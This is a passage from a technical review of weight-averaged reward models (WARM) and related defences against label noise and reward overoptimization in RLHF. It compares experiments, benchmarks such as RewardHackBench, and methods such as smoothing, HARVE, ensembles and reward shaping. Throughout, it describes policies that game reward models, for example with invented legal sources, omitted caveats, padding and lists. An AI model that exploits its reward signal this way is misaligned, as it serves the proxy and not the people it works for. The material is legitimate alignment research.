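| Out-of-distribution | 70.8–71.6% | 69–72.6% | Higher |

Ramé and colleagues conclude that weight averaging memorizes less than an ensemble and generalizes better. Their results support the first claim more clearly. They plotted the difference in accuracy between the two methods for many pairs of models, on an axis that runs from about six points in the ensemble's favor to two points in the average's favor. The long tail on the ensemble's side comes from the swapped training pairs.

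Reduced memorization also explains the average's small loss of accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs. The member models were about 90% accurate on these pairs but only about 77% accurate on validation pairs, so they had memorized many correct labels too. The loss does no harm if the average is at least as accurate as its members on new pairs.

Averaging removes only a small part of the memorization. A reward model that had memorized nothing would treat a swapped training pair like any new pair, choosing the truly better summary about 77% of the time and agreeing with the wrong label about 23% of the time. In the main test, the members and their average all agreed with the wrong label at least 45% of the time. Memorization therefore added more than 20 percentage points, and averaging two members removed at most four. A bigger soup should do better if the theory of rarely learned features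 is right, but these accuracy tests averaged only two members.

The gain on new text is small too. In the main test by Ramé and colleagues, every curve lies within 0.8 points, although they describe the average as "far better" than the ensemble on out-of-distribution pairs. Swapping the labels had lowered accuracy on this set by about five points, and averaging two members recovered less than a fifth of that.

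Differences between training runs were often larger. The plots for the four kinds of data appear to show the eight other pairs of members in the same order. If they do, the pair that repeated the fewest wrong labels (32 to 33.5%) reached 71.8 to 72.6% accuracy on unfamiliar summaries, while the pair that repeated the most (45 to 57.5%) reached 69 to 71.5%. This supports the view that memorizing wrong labels makes a reward model less accurate on new text. It also suggests that a developer could reduce memorization before averaging by changing how each member is trained, perhaps with a lower learning rate, more dropout or fewer passes over the data.

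### Random errors and consistent errors

Randomly swapped labels are the kind of error that averaging is best suited to. Suppose that 90% of labelers would prefer response A to response B. If a quarter of all labels are swapped at random, A still wins 70% of the recorded comparisons. The gap between the scores that best fits these labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A stays ahead. For any preference p and swap rate ε, the recorded preference is

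$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

which is on the same side of one half as p whenever ε is below one half. With unlimited data, random swaps would therefore leave every ranking unchanged. They do damage because data are limited and a network can memorize individual wrong labels, which averaging partly cancels.

Consistent labeling errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of careful labelers prefer a short answer to a padded one, but a quarter of the labels come from tired people who always pick the longer answer. The short answer then wins 0.75 × 60% = 45% of comparisons. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the reward model more likely to rank the padded answer higher. Averaging more models doesn't help, because they are all trained on labels that favor the padded answer.

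Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument in general form. They treat the recorded preference as an average over the states labelers may be in, such as rested or distressed:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

If the effects of labelers' states are independent and centered on a stable preference, they behave like random noise and average out as the dataset grows. If working conditions consistently shift judgments in one direction, the shift remains in the average even when labelers work independently. Labelers who share the same conditions also make correlated errors, so each additional label adds less new information. The paper proposes ways to audit for this bias but contains no experiment, so the size of the effect in real preference data is unknown.

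Ramé and colleagues' data probably contain consistent errors, because PaLM-L supplied all the labels. If PaLM-L is biased toward a certain style, that bias affects both the training and test labels. A reward model that learns the bias will score as more accurate, so their accuracy tests can't detect the problem.

The random swaps came on top of PaLM-L's own mistakes. If PaLM-L were wrong on 20% of pairs, swapping a quarter of all the labels would raise the share of wrong labels to 35%, which is probably more than most human datasets contain. But the added noise was random, and a smaller number of consistent errors could be harder to correct.

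Human errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger, and simulates mistakes that are more common when the two are about equally strong. It describes this as more realistic than uniform noise because people disagree more about ambiguous cases.

### Where the errors fall

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much it matters which labels are wrong. He trained reward models on about 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, using base models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. In one set of runs he swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. In another he swapped 30%, choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest score gaps.

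Swapping the close pairs did far more damage. In the smaller model, it changed which response scored higher on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for swapping the clear pairs and about 20% for swapping 30% of pairs at random. Wu attributes this to close pairs having a disproportionate effect on what a reward model learns.

Reversing the labels on clear pairs did little more damage than random swaps, which is surprising because reversing the most obvious judgments would be expected to teach the model something badly wrong. One experiment on one dataset is not enough to settle why. But if errors on close pairs are both the most common and the most harmful, a test with uniform swaps will underestimate the damage from real label noise. Ramé and colleagues used uniform swaps, so their results don't show whether averaging would help as much when errors are concentrated on close pairs.

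In Wu's experiment, randomly swapping more labels also made the reward scores depend more on response length. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Length is easy to measure and still predicts some of the labels, so a model may rely on it when better evidence is hard to learn. In WARM, random label noise could therefore produce a shortcut that all the members share. Averaging would then remove some of the memorized labels but keep the stronger preference for length.

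Some of this damage barely affected accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although its ranking changed on 11% of test pairs. Many of those changes must have canceled out, with newly correct rankings offsetting new errors. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, and halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A comparison based only on accuracy could therefore miss differences between an averaged model and its members that would matter in reinforcement learning.

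Wu's models trained on each pair once, whereas WARM's members probably trained on each pair several times. A model that encounters a wrong label only once has less opportunity to memorize it. This might partly explain why accuracy fell only slightly for Wu's models but by five points in the WARM experiment, though the two experiments also differ in data, model and test set.

Wu also had 50 people compare chatbot responses. On some trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials, and many gave reasons that fitted the rejected response. This suggests that many of these preferences are weak and that asking people to justify a choice is a poor way to catch mistakes. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the original choices may have been sensible.

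### Other ways to handle wrong labels

A developer can also change the training loss. The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. If L(y⁺, y⁻) is the usual loss when y⁺ is the preferred response, the smoothed loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y^+,y^-) + \varepsilon\,L(y^-,y^+)$$

where ε is the assumed chance that a label is wrong. With the usual loss, training always pushes the two scores farther apart. With smoothing, it stops when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, that happens at a gap of 2.2. The model can still learn a wrong label, but it has no reason to become extremely confident about it.

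Another method tries to undo the effect of the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The loss has the same logistic form, so the correction also works for reward models:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,L(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

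If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the pair, this loss, averaged over the possible errors, equals the loss on the correct label. The guide puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation.

The second term has opposite signs in the two formulas, which matters for memorization. At ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite label. It falls without limit as the gap between the scores grows, so training never stops pushing them apart. The correction is right on average over a large dataset, but it can make a network that can memorize its training data even more confident about the wrong labels. Smoothing limits overconfidence but introduces a bias toward small gaps.

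*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports the effect of smoothing on a reward model for music that was first trained on machine-generated labels and then fine-tuned on real preferences. Without smoothing, the loss on real data rose substantially during the first stage while accuracy changed much less, a sign that the model was becoming too confident in its mistakes. With smoothing, test accuracy stayed at about 75.3%, plus or minus one point, whether the first stage lasted 2,000 or 20,000 steps. Smoothing mainly helped by making the result less dependent on when training stopped.

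Labelers can also report how strong each preference is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe an earlier method that sets the target probability at 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a negligible one. Training then aims for reward gaps of about 2.9 and 0.6 respectively, so a mislabeled close pair does less damage. They object that these targets are arbitrary, and propose a model that learns from the data how large a gap each level of preference represents. Strength ratings add information that a simple choice between two responses leaves out, but using them relies on labelers knowing when they are unsure.

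These methods can be combined with averaging, for instance by training each model with a smoothed loss and then averaging the weights. Ramé and colleagues mention label smoothing but compare WARM only with single models and ensembles, so it's unclear how much averaging would add for someone who already uses smoothing. Comparing the two would be useful because smoothing needs one training run and averaging needs several. Smoothing and the corrected loss also share averaging's main weakness, which is that they can't detect when labelers consistently prefer the wrong response.

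### Responses written to mislead a reward model

The summaries in the out-of-distribution set were unfamiliar, but they weren't chosen for fooling the reward models under test. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N do select for responses that fool the reward model. Suppose that one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. At most about 0.2% of random pairs would contain a flawed response, so accuracy would hardly change. But best-of-N with N = 1,000 would select a flawed response about 63% of the time.

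Benchmarks of deliberately misleading responses come closer to this situation. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a good response and a "hacked" one that is polished but flawed in a particular way. The flaws fall into 13 patterns, such as inventing legal sources, leaving out part of a legal test, or removing appropriate words of caution.

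For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. These hacked answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a reward model can't do well or badly just by favoring longer or shorter answers. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

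Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but the results for single patterns varied much more:

| Pattern | Lowest of the eight models | Highest of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing who has the burden of proof | 87.1% | 100% |
| Omitting part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Removing words of caution | 21.4% | 77.1% |

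Larger models weren't always more robust. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9%, less than a 3-billion-parameter model at 82.8%. A model can also have a good overall average despite a serious weakness. The model that preferred the more cautious answer only 21.4% of the time was still right on 74.2% of all the test pairs.

All eight models did poorly or only moderately well on answers that left out part of a legal test. None of them is described as a weight average, so these results don't show how WARM would do. But if members trained on one preference dataset all have this weakness, their average will probably have it too.

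Other weaknesses differ even between similar models. Two of the eight are based on the same 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but one preferred the good answer to an answer with invented sources 85.5% of the time, and the other did so only 43.5% of the time. Averaging can help more when members differ in this way. However, those two models came from different developers. WARM's members share their preference data, so they would probably be more alike.

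Liu and colleagues also propose a more targeted remedy, HARVE. They collect examples where a reward model scores the hacked response above the good one, and measure how the features entering the model's output layer differ between the two responses. They change the output layer's weights to make it less sensitive to those differences. The method leaves the rest of the network unchanged and needs no further training.

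On held-out examples of the patterns it targeted, HARVE raised accuracy by an average of 21.1 points across the eight models. Fine-tuning on the same hacked examples, mixed with ordinary preference data, raised it much less. HARVE's gain was also far larger than the gain from averaging on unfamiliar summaries, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Unlike averaging, HARVE can correct an error that every member shares, but a developer first has to know about the error and collect examples of it. Averaging needs no such examples and may reduce errors that nobody has identified, if the members don't all make them. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the edited reward models produce better policies.

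## How much overoptimization did averaging remove in the original experiments?

In the experiments by Ramé and colleagues, averaging let the policy improve more before overoptimization began, but the control reward still collapsed when training went on long enough. In their best-known result, a policy trained with a six-member average beat one trained with the best single member in 79.4% of comparisons. The evidence that averaging delayed overoptimization and helped the policy is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

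### How they trained and judged the policies

The policy was PaLM-XS, which has 8 billion parameters according to slides by Ramé and colleagues, compared with 1 billion for the reward models. They trained it with a modified version of REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. A second PaLM-XS network, the value model, predicts the reward that a summary of a given post x would normally get. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights θ according to the difference between the actual reward for a summary y and this prediction:

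$$\Delta\theta \propto \big(R(x,y) - V(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and V is the value model's prediction of R. If R is higher than V, such as 5 when V is 4, the policy becomes more likely to write that summary, and if R is lower, such as 3, it becomes less likely to. Ramé and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and a policy warm-up of 2,000 steps. In the main runs, the KL coefficient β was 0.003, so a policy with a KL divergence of 1,000 would lose 3 points of reward.

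The original experiments compared six reward models, all made from the same ten training runs. Two were the most accurate individual models from those runs. The other four were a prediction ensemble of those two, a weight average of the same two, a weight average of the best six, and a weight average of all ten.

Two models evaluated the policies. The larger PaLM-XS reward model, which was 80.1% accurate on unfamiliar summaries, provided the control reward. Because it was pretrained separately, it is less likely to share the members' mistakes. PaLM-L, the 340-billion-parameter model that had labeled the training data, picked the better of two policies' summaries, which gives a win rate.

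### A later collapse from a higher peak

The control reward rose at first and later fell. As the number of averaged members increased from two to six to ten, it peaked higher and stayed high for longer. Policies trained with the two-member ensemble overoptimized early, and they earned a significantly lower control reward than policies trained with the weight average of the same two members.

A delay measured in training steps could just mean that the policy was changing more slowly. If averaging brings the scores closer together, the KL penalty has more relative weight, and the policy takes longer to reach the outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Ramé and colleagues therefore plotted the control reward against the KL divergence as well. The averaged models still did better, so slower change can't be the whole explanation.

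They repeated the runs with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty. These are the approximate limits of their plots, which cover all the reward models in each set of runs:

| KL coefficient β | Training steps | Highest KL divergence | Range of control reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17,500 | 700 | 2 to 10 |
| 0.003 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3 to 11 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 2,000 | −7.5 to 10 |

With the weakest penalty, at least one policy ended up far worse than any policy in the other runs. A strong penalty avoids this but may stop the policy before it has learned much. Ramé and colleagues found that the best penalty strength, β, was lower for WARM than for a single reward model. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty only determines where a policy ends up on the curve of gold score against KL divergence. If averaging moves the curve's peak to a higher KL divergence, a developer should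 let the policy move further from its starting point.

### Win rates

After 3,500 steps with the six-member average, the policy beat its starting model in 99.8% of PaLM-L's comparisons, the highest win rate of any policy. According to the slides, the figure for reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model was 98.5%. Near 100%, a small difference in win rate can mean a large difference in quality. Based on these two figures, the first policy would beat the second about 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

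The direct comparison, in which the single-member policy had trained for 3,000 steps, gave a win rate of 79.4%. A win rate measures how often one policy does better, but not by how much. A policy that was very slightly better on every post would win every comparison if the judge could detect the difference. If the difference in quality were normally distributed across posts, a 79.4% win rate would require its mean to be 0.82 standard deviations above zero. That is a substantial advantage relative to the variation between posts, but the summaries could still be only modestly better.

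Averaging all ten members delayed the collapse further, but the policy's peak quality, as measured with PaLM-L, was no higher than with six. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four members were less accurate than the first six. Adding members is therefore not always worthwhile, even when they have already been trained.

### When a quarter of the labels are wrong

Ramé and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with reward models trained on the data with 25% of labels swapped. They set β to 0.01 and averaged up to six members. The weight averages again did better than the single members and the two-member ensemble, and averaging six members did better than averaging two.

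However, averaging fell far short of offsetting the harm from the swapped labels. The control reward peaked at about 7, compared with about 10 for the original labels at the same β. The runs with the original labels lasted longer, which may explain part of this gap. Another likely reason is that random swaps shrink the differences between scores, as in the earlier example where the gap fell from 2.2 to 0.85. The same KL penalty then constrains the policy more. The KL divergence stayed below about 175 in these runs, compared with 700 for the original labels. A lower β might have produced a better policy or an earlier collapse, but the paper reports only one value for the swapped labels.

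### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is a simpler test of a reward model because it involves no policy training, which would add further variation. Ramé and colleagues generated up to 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts with a PaLM policy, and up to 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts with a policy based on T5, another Google language model. The KL divergence is at most log 8 − 7/8 = 1.2 nats for the PaLM policy and log 1,000 − 999/1,000 = 5.9 nats for the T5 policy, far below the hundreds of nats in the reinforcement learning runs.

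The six-member average selected summaries with the highest control reward, followed by the two-member average. The figures below are approximate readings from the plots. The last column compares each method with the member that was most accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

| Policy and largest N | Labels | Range of control reward | Largest lead over the most accurate member |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 | Original | 4.0 to 5.75 | 0.14 |
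| PaLM, 8 | 25% swapped | 3.0 to 5.0 | 0.25 |
| T5, 1,000 | Original | 3.0 to 7.0 | 0.35 |
| T5, 1,000 | 25% swapped | 3.0 to 6.5 | 0.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having more summaries to choose from. With the original labels, the largest gain from averaging was less than a tenth of the range in control reward. The gain was a larger share of the range with swapped labels, as expected if averaging reduces the effect of label noise.

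PaLM-L's judgments show a similar pattern. For the T5 summaries, WARM's choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a random choice. But the other reward models' choices also did well, winning about 38% to 50% of comparisons against the six-member average with the original labels and 30% to 50% with swapped labels. The six-member average therefore won at most about 62% and 70% of the time, respectively, less than the 79.4% in reinforcement learning. One reason is that all the reward models choose from the same summaries, so they may often pick the same one.

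In the runs with the original labels, the chosen summaries kept improving up to N = 1,000. Averaging had little overoptimization to prevent, so its lead came mainly from ranking ordinary summaries better.

Another best-of-N experiment followed the synthetic set-up of Gao and colleagues. The control reward model that scored the test also labeled the training pairs, so the labels contained no errors by that standard. WARM still beat the single members and the ensemble, but its lead over the most accurate member was at most about 0.125. For T5 summaries, the largest lead rose from 0.125 with these labels to 0.35 with PaLM-L's labels and 0.6 when a quarter of PaLM-L's labels were swapped.

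That order suggests that averaging helps most when labels are noisy, but still helps a little when they aren't. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Ramé and colleagues noticed that labeling with the control model also changed the members' diversity. They chose PaLM-L's labels for the main experiments because they considered that set-up more realistic.

### Weak points in the comparison

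The largest gap in the design is that the ensemble never had more than two members, a limit Ramé and colleagues attribute to the computation required. Their results therefore can't show whether averaging weights or averaging predictions works better with six members. Some or all of the improvement from averaging six models' weights instead of two might also have appeared in a larger ensemble.

The comparison at two members is fairer because both methods used the same members. Surprisingly, the ensemble's policy did much worse, even though the two methods had nearly the same accuracy and theory predicts similar scores when the members are close together. Reinforcement learning may have magnified a small difference between the reward models. Chance could also have contributed, because a single reinforcement learning run can go unusually well or badly, and Ramé and colleagues report no repeated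 runs or confidence intervals for these policies. The ensemble also did worse in best-of-N and with swapped labels, so chance is less likely to explain the direction of the difference, but its size remains uncertain.

Another concern is that PaLM-L, the judge, also produced the training labels. This is acceptable for testing whether a policy exploits the small reward model's failure to imitate PaLM-L, because a mistake that only the small model makes will lower the win rate. But, like the accuracy tests, the win rate can't detect PaLM-L's own biases, and a policy that exploits them will win more comparisons. The control reward is only partly independent, since Ramé and colleagues measured its accuracy by agreement with PaLM-L. Neither measure can replace a comparison by people. Averaging can't be expected to remove a preference that all the members share, and in a later test, *Alignment Tampering*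 (2026), bias also grew during reinforcement learning with WARM.

The different training lengths also affect the 79.4% figure. The averaged model's policy had trained for 3,500 steps and the single member's for 3,000. If the policy barely changes during the 2,000-step warm-up, the first had 1,500 steps of real training and the second had 1,000. According to the slides, control reward was highest at 3,500 steps. Comparing each policy at its best step would be reasonable, since a developer would want to stop there, but Ramé and colleagues don't explain why they chose 3,000 for the single member.

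Win rates at equal numbers of steps appear only in a plot, which covers training lengths of 2,000 to 6,000 steps and all three values of β. Its axis runs from 20% to 80%, so the highest equal-step win rate seems to be close to 79.4%, but the single member's policy appears to have been ahead in at least one setting. No single equal-step number can replace 79.4%, because the win rate depends on when training stops and how strong the penalty is.

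Another of their tests makes it unlikely that the extra 500 steps explain the whole advantage. They compared the six-member policy from step 3,500 with the other policies throughout steps 2,000 to 6,000, and none won more than half the time, so the single member's policy lost even at its best point in that range.

That test used only β = 0.003, though. The best β is higher for a single model than for WARM, so the single model might have done better with a stronger KL penalty. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each reward model before measuring the win rate. Ramé and colleagues varied β for both in their control reward plots, where WARM gave the better trade-off between control reward and KL divergence, but they don't report a win rate between the best policy from each.

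### Why small accuracy gains can go with large policy differences

Averaging improved pairwise accuracy by less than one point in the main two-member tests. A gain this small is compatible with a 79.4% win rate because a policy can exploit an error that affects very few test pairs, as in the earlier example of a flaw in one response out of a thousand.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a policy. They trained ten reward models based on Llama 3 8B, swapping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured a policy's gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

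The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

The quality of the responses in the test pairs also mattered. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when a pair contrasted a very good response with a middling one, because the policy soon writes mostly good responses. For best-of-N, pairs contrasting a middling response with a poor one were more useful. Ramé and colleagues' test set includes summaries from models that had only been pretrained, so many of its pairs are probably easy. Getting better at telling good summaries from excellent ones would hardly change a reward model's accuracy on those pairs, but it could matter a great deal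 late in training.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. If the likely responses all get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when their ranking is perfect. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

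$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time, other things being equal. Razin and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

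Averaging can usefully change the gaps between scores. Suppose two reward models both score a clear summary 1 point higher than a muddled one, but one adds a point for padding and the other subtracts a point. Their average keeps the full reward for clarity and gives none for padding, so training rewards the policy for writing clearly but not for adding words. If padded summaries are rare in the test set, accuracy will hardly change. An ensemble would have the same benefit, so this can explain why combining models helps but not why averaging weights did better than averaging predictions.

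Ramé and colleagues also suggest that averaging weights should make reinforcement learning more stable by smoothing the reward. If averaging removes features that only a few runs learn, small changes in a summary should cause fewer sharp changes in its score. They cite earlier research on smooth rewards to support this, but they did not measure smoothness in WARM.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also shows how a small improvement in a reward model can have a large effect. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score is d(a − b log d), which peaks at

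$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 5.0, at a KL divergence of about 403. If a slightly better reward model lowers b by 4%, to 0.24, the peak rises to 5.7 and moves to a KL divergence of about 563. The policy can reach a 40% higher KL divergence before its gold score starts to fall, and its best score is 13% higher. These numbers are only an illustration, because Ramé and colleagues didn't fit this formula to their runs, but their plots show the same pattern.

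A small gain in accuracy can therefore accompany a much better policy, but it doesn't guarantee one. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models trained for relevance, factuality and completeness did best with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Ramé and colleagues saw a mild case of this when choosing among T5 summaries, where their second most accurate member did better than the most accurate one. WARM's small accuracy gains are weak evidence that it will produce better policies, so most of the case for it has to come from experiments that train and compare policies.

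## Have other groups found the same, and how do prediction ensembles compare?

Other groups have also trained better policies with a weight-averaged reward model than with a single one, but they tested WARM as a baseline for their own methods. WARM appears to do slightly better than a prediction ensemble that takes the mean score, and about as well as ensembles that combine scores more cautiously. This ranking comes from two studies, neither of which compared a weight average with an ensemble of the same reward models.

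### Three ways to combine scores

Prediction ensembles were the better-studied remedy when DeepMind proposed WARM. Coste and colleagues had tested three rules for combining the members' scores:

- Mean scoring takes the average of the scores.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, as a penalty for disagreement.

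Suppose five members all give one response a score of 1. For a second response, four members give 0.5 and the fifth wrongly gives 4. Mean scoring ranks the second response higher, by 1.2 to 1. Worst-case scoring gives the second response 0.5. The variance of its scores is 1.96, so uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ at 0.5 gives it 0.22. Both of these rules rank the first response higher.

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In the main tests, the ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each. They trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in random seed, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers also swapped 25% of the labels.

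They used best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with swapped ones. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy and when there was more preference data.

With swapped labels, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimization, but under mean scoring the gold score still peaked and then fell. Weight averaging might have the same problem, because its scores approximate the mean. However, Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights suppresses one member's mistakes more strongly than averaging scores does.

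In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and the policy then ended with a much lower gold score. The mean did worse than the cautious rules, partly because the policy trained on it evidently moved toward responses that some members overrated. With correct labels, the variance between members' scores almost tripled during training under mean scoring but grew only a little under uncertainty-weighted scoring.

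Ensembles with four members did noticeably better than those with three, but a fifth member usually added little. DeepMind's ensemble had only two members, so its results probably understate how well prediction ensembles can work.

### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used real preference data instead of a gold model's labels, and asked how much an ensemble depends on the differences between its members. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and size, from which they could build a "finetune ensemble" of five models with the same pretraining or a "pretrain ensemble" of five with different pretraining.

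The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

These are the win rates of best-of-N summaries against those of the starting policy, for reward models with 3 billion parameters and a larger T5 reward model as the judge:

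| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

The finetune ensemble achieved less than half of the pretrain ensemble's gain. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, WARM approximates the finetune ensemble because it has to start from one pretrained network. A developer who already has several pretrained models, or can afford them, could get a larger benefit from an ensemble of them than Eisenstein and colleagues got from the finetune ensemble.

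The order was the same in reinforcement learning. The larger model's score fell during training most often with single reward models, less often but still in many cases with finetune ensembles, and least often with pretrain ensembles. Judging with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, revealed more overoptimization than judging with T5. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate a policy's quality. This concern also applies to WARM's original win rates.

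Even the pretrain ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues documented five such cases:

- Answers from the helpful assistant increasingly took the form of lists. The share rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
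- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers, which made them less specific.

The first case is the most worrying for averaging. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels did not obviously favor lists. The members still extrapolated in the same direction on unfamiliar text, even though they were pretrained separately. WARM's members have more in common than these did, so averaging their weights is unlikely to remove such errors.

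Eisenstein and colleagues also disagree with Coste and colleagues about how to combine scores. Eisenstein's group found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually the best or close to it. The two studies used different models, data and labels, so it's hard to tell which of these explains the disagreement. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so one member's scores could all be 10 points lower than the others'. Worst-case scoring would then use only that member's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. Mean scoring doesn't need this correction to rank responses, because adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change their order.

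### WARM compared with reward shaping

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, provide the clearest outside evidence that weight averaging reduces overoptimization. Reward shaping leaves the reward model alone and transforms its score before the reinforcement learning algorithm uses it. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's response y with K responses from the starting model:

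$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}}_k)\big)$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats a reference response. Since a probability can't exceed 1, raising an already high score adds little reward. With one reference response, raising the policy's lead from 0 to 3 points adds 0.45 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.04. This reduces the incentive to reach the extreme scores where reward models are least reliable. They used ten reference responses by default and found that one worked about as well.

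They trained policies based on Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 prompts. For WARM, they averaged five reward models with different random seeds and learning rates from 3e-6 to 7e-6. After one pass over the prompts, they compared each policy with the starting model on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate adjusted for response length, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. The judge was the large language model DeepSeek-V3.

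| Method | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Min-max scaling, another form of reward shaping, uses the lowest and highest scores so far to map each score onto a range from 0 to 1. Of the three changes to the reward model, only WARM prevented a collapse. The other two, an added regularization term and a separate output for length, both ended with a win rate of 0%.

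But the 60-point gap between WARM and plain PPO exaggerates how much averaging improves a policy, because plain PPO had collapsed by the end of the run. Some of its responses were meaningless strings of technical terms. A developer who watched the win rate would have stopped much earlier. Fu and colleagues concede that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate and mainly gives developers a longer period in which to stop. WARM's benefit may be similar, which would fit the delayed collapse in DeepMind's own experiments. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rates of WARM and min-max scaling declined, while PAR's stayed fairly stable.

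The benchmark comparison also used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005 for every method. In a separate test of plain PPO, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A stronger penalty might therefore have narrowed the gap between plain PPO and WARM.

A developer could combine PAR and WARM by averaging the reward models and then passing the averaged model's score through the sigmoid, although Fu and colleagues compare the two methods only as alternatives.

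### An indirect comparison with three ensembles

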